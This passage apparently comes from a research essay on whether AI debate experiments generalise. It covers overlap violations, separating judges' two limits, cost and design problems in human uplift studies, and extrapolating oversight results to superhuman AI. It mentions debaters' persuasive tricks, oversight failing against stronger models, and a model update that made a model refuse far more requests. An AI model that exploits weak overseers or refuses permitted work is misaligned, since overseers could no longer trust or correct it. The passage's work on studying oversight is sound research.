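Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, shows that the resulting error depends on what share of cases the experiment leaves out and how differently the treatment works for them. The paper's main example is a programme of cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda. The grants increased participants' vocational training by 337 hours. Reweighting the sample to resemble the region's population reduced the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had completed a grant application and passed a screening, which many people in the region couldn't or wouldn't have done. Reweighting can't show how a grant would affect those people, even with perfect measurements of everyone's motivation.

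Huang suggests calculating how different the missing group would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the invented example, debate would have to lower accuracy by 9.2 points in the missing cases to cancel the whole benefit. A loss that large is quite possible, since Gemma-3-4B lost about 25 points.

### Two limits in one judge

Many judges in hidden-text experiments lack both the text and some ability. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, analyse a problem of this form. Suppose debate adds nothing for experts who can see the text and 12 points for lay people who can't. A developer wants to know how much it would help lay people who can see the text. If the two limits contribute separately, then

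θ₁ + θ₂ = 12

where θ₁ is the gain that comes from lacking expertise and θ₂ the gain that comes from lacking the text. The developer needs θ₁, but the experiment gives only the sum. Testing more judges of the same two kinds would make the 12 more precise and still wouldn't separate the two parts.

Boyarsky and colleagues recommend reporting a range under a stated assumption. If neither limit can change the gain by more than 10 points, θ₁ must lie between 2 and 10. This range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than giving a single figure. The method assumes that the effects add up, which may be false, since a lay judge may get little from a text they can't follow. The study of proofs can test this directly if the researchers also include the missing combinations, which are mathematicians with the proof and lay people without it.

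Comparisons between published experiments have the same problem on a larger scale. Boyarsky and colleagues try to predict the effect of small loans on household revenues in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, but their model has nine terms for differences in interest rates, loan sizes and other lending conditions. Adding borrowers in each country wouldn't add comparisons between countries. Debate experiments also differ in their models, judges, questions and rules, so we can't tell from a handful of them which difference changed the result.

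### Changing models, changing people and cost

Researchers who run human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI improves people's performance, have already encountered many of the practical problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of these researchers in the summer of 2025 for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026).

Models can change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Storing the debates in advance avoids this problem, but it doesn't work for protocols in which the judge questions the AI. For those, the developer would have to keep one version running until the study ended.

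People also change with experience. Another interviewee expected that a complete novice would get little from an AI at first but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Judges might similarly learn to recognise a debater's tricks, or come to trust the AI too much. Interviewees suggested measuring participants' experience with AI and balancing it between groups, or training everyone beforehand. They also worried that participants who are supposed to work without AI would cheat, since they can easily open a chatbot. Some proposed restricted laptops, or a period after the study in which people could admit to cheating without penalty.

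Cost may be the hardest problem. The studies in the interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Testing five protocols and an unaided condition, with 750 judgements in each, would take 4,500 judgements per arm. If each person gave ten, the study would need 450 mathematicians. One interviewee who studied legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Another said that when reviewers ask for results with a different model, researchers have to recruit new participants, whereas they could rerun an automated test.

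Lack of money is only one reason such studies are rare. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who named time, funding and access to participants as the main barriers to research with people. Respondents with a technical background also tended to value such research less, and they collaborated less across disciplines.

Researchers could save money by using shorter debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit in the pairs where debate helped, and judges reached the same verdict with and without the later rounds at least 94% of the time. Researchers could also run pilots with model judges and test only the most promising protocols on people. But people and models have responded differently to debate, so a pilot could eliminate a protocol that would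 have helped people.

### Gaps too large to test

Even a perfect version of this study would only compare lay people with mathematicians. Safety researchers worry most about the gap between the best human experts and an AI far more capable than they are, and no current experiment tests that gap. In Huang's terms, such cases have no chance of being in the sample. An artificial limit that predicts the real gap for lay judges may therefore fail to predict it for experts judging such an AI.

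Researchers can respond by testing for a trend across judges at several levels, such as people with no advanced mathematics, undergraduates, graduate students, and mathematicians from other fields. In the hidden-text arm, they could vary how much of the proof the judges see. They would then use the gains at the smaller gaps to predict the gain at the largest one before measuring it. Suppose debate's gains are 4, 6 and 5 points when the judges' unaided accuracy is 10, 20 and 30 points below that of an expert with the proof. A straight line fitted to these invented figures predicts a gain of 6 points at a gap of 40. If the actual gain is −3, the trend fails within the range that people can test, and nobody should rely on it for larger gaps.

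A trend that passes this test could still stop holding later. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's skill at an oversight game is flat while the model is too weak to play, rises with its general ability, and flattens again once it has mastered the game. A researcher who sees only the rising part can't tell where it ends. Engels and colleagues also predict that oversight succeeds less often with stronger AI systems, even when the gap in ability between overseer and AI stays the same. Researchers would therefore need to vary the AI's ability as well as the size of the gap.

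Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues looked for a trend of this kind with five AI models and one judge model. Under debate, the models that were better at persuading the judge also had more to gain from arguing for the truth, but there was no clear trend under consultancy. They describe the experiment as small and say such a trend can't guarantee anything about superhuman systems.

Computer-checked proofs could extend the range of gaps that researchers can test, at least in mathematics. They provide a known correct answer even when the argument is too hard for most mathematicians to assess, so specialists could serve as the weak judges. Researchers could plant errors in the proofs to create flawed versions, though planted errors may be easier to spot than those an AI makes by itself. For gaps that nobody can yet test, researchers could publish their predictions and check them when more capable models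 arrive.
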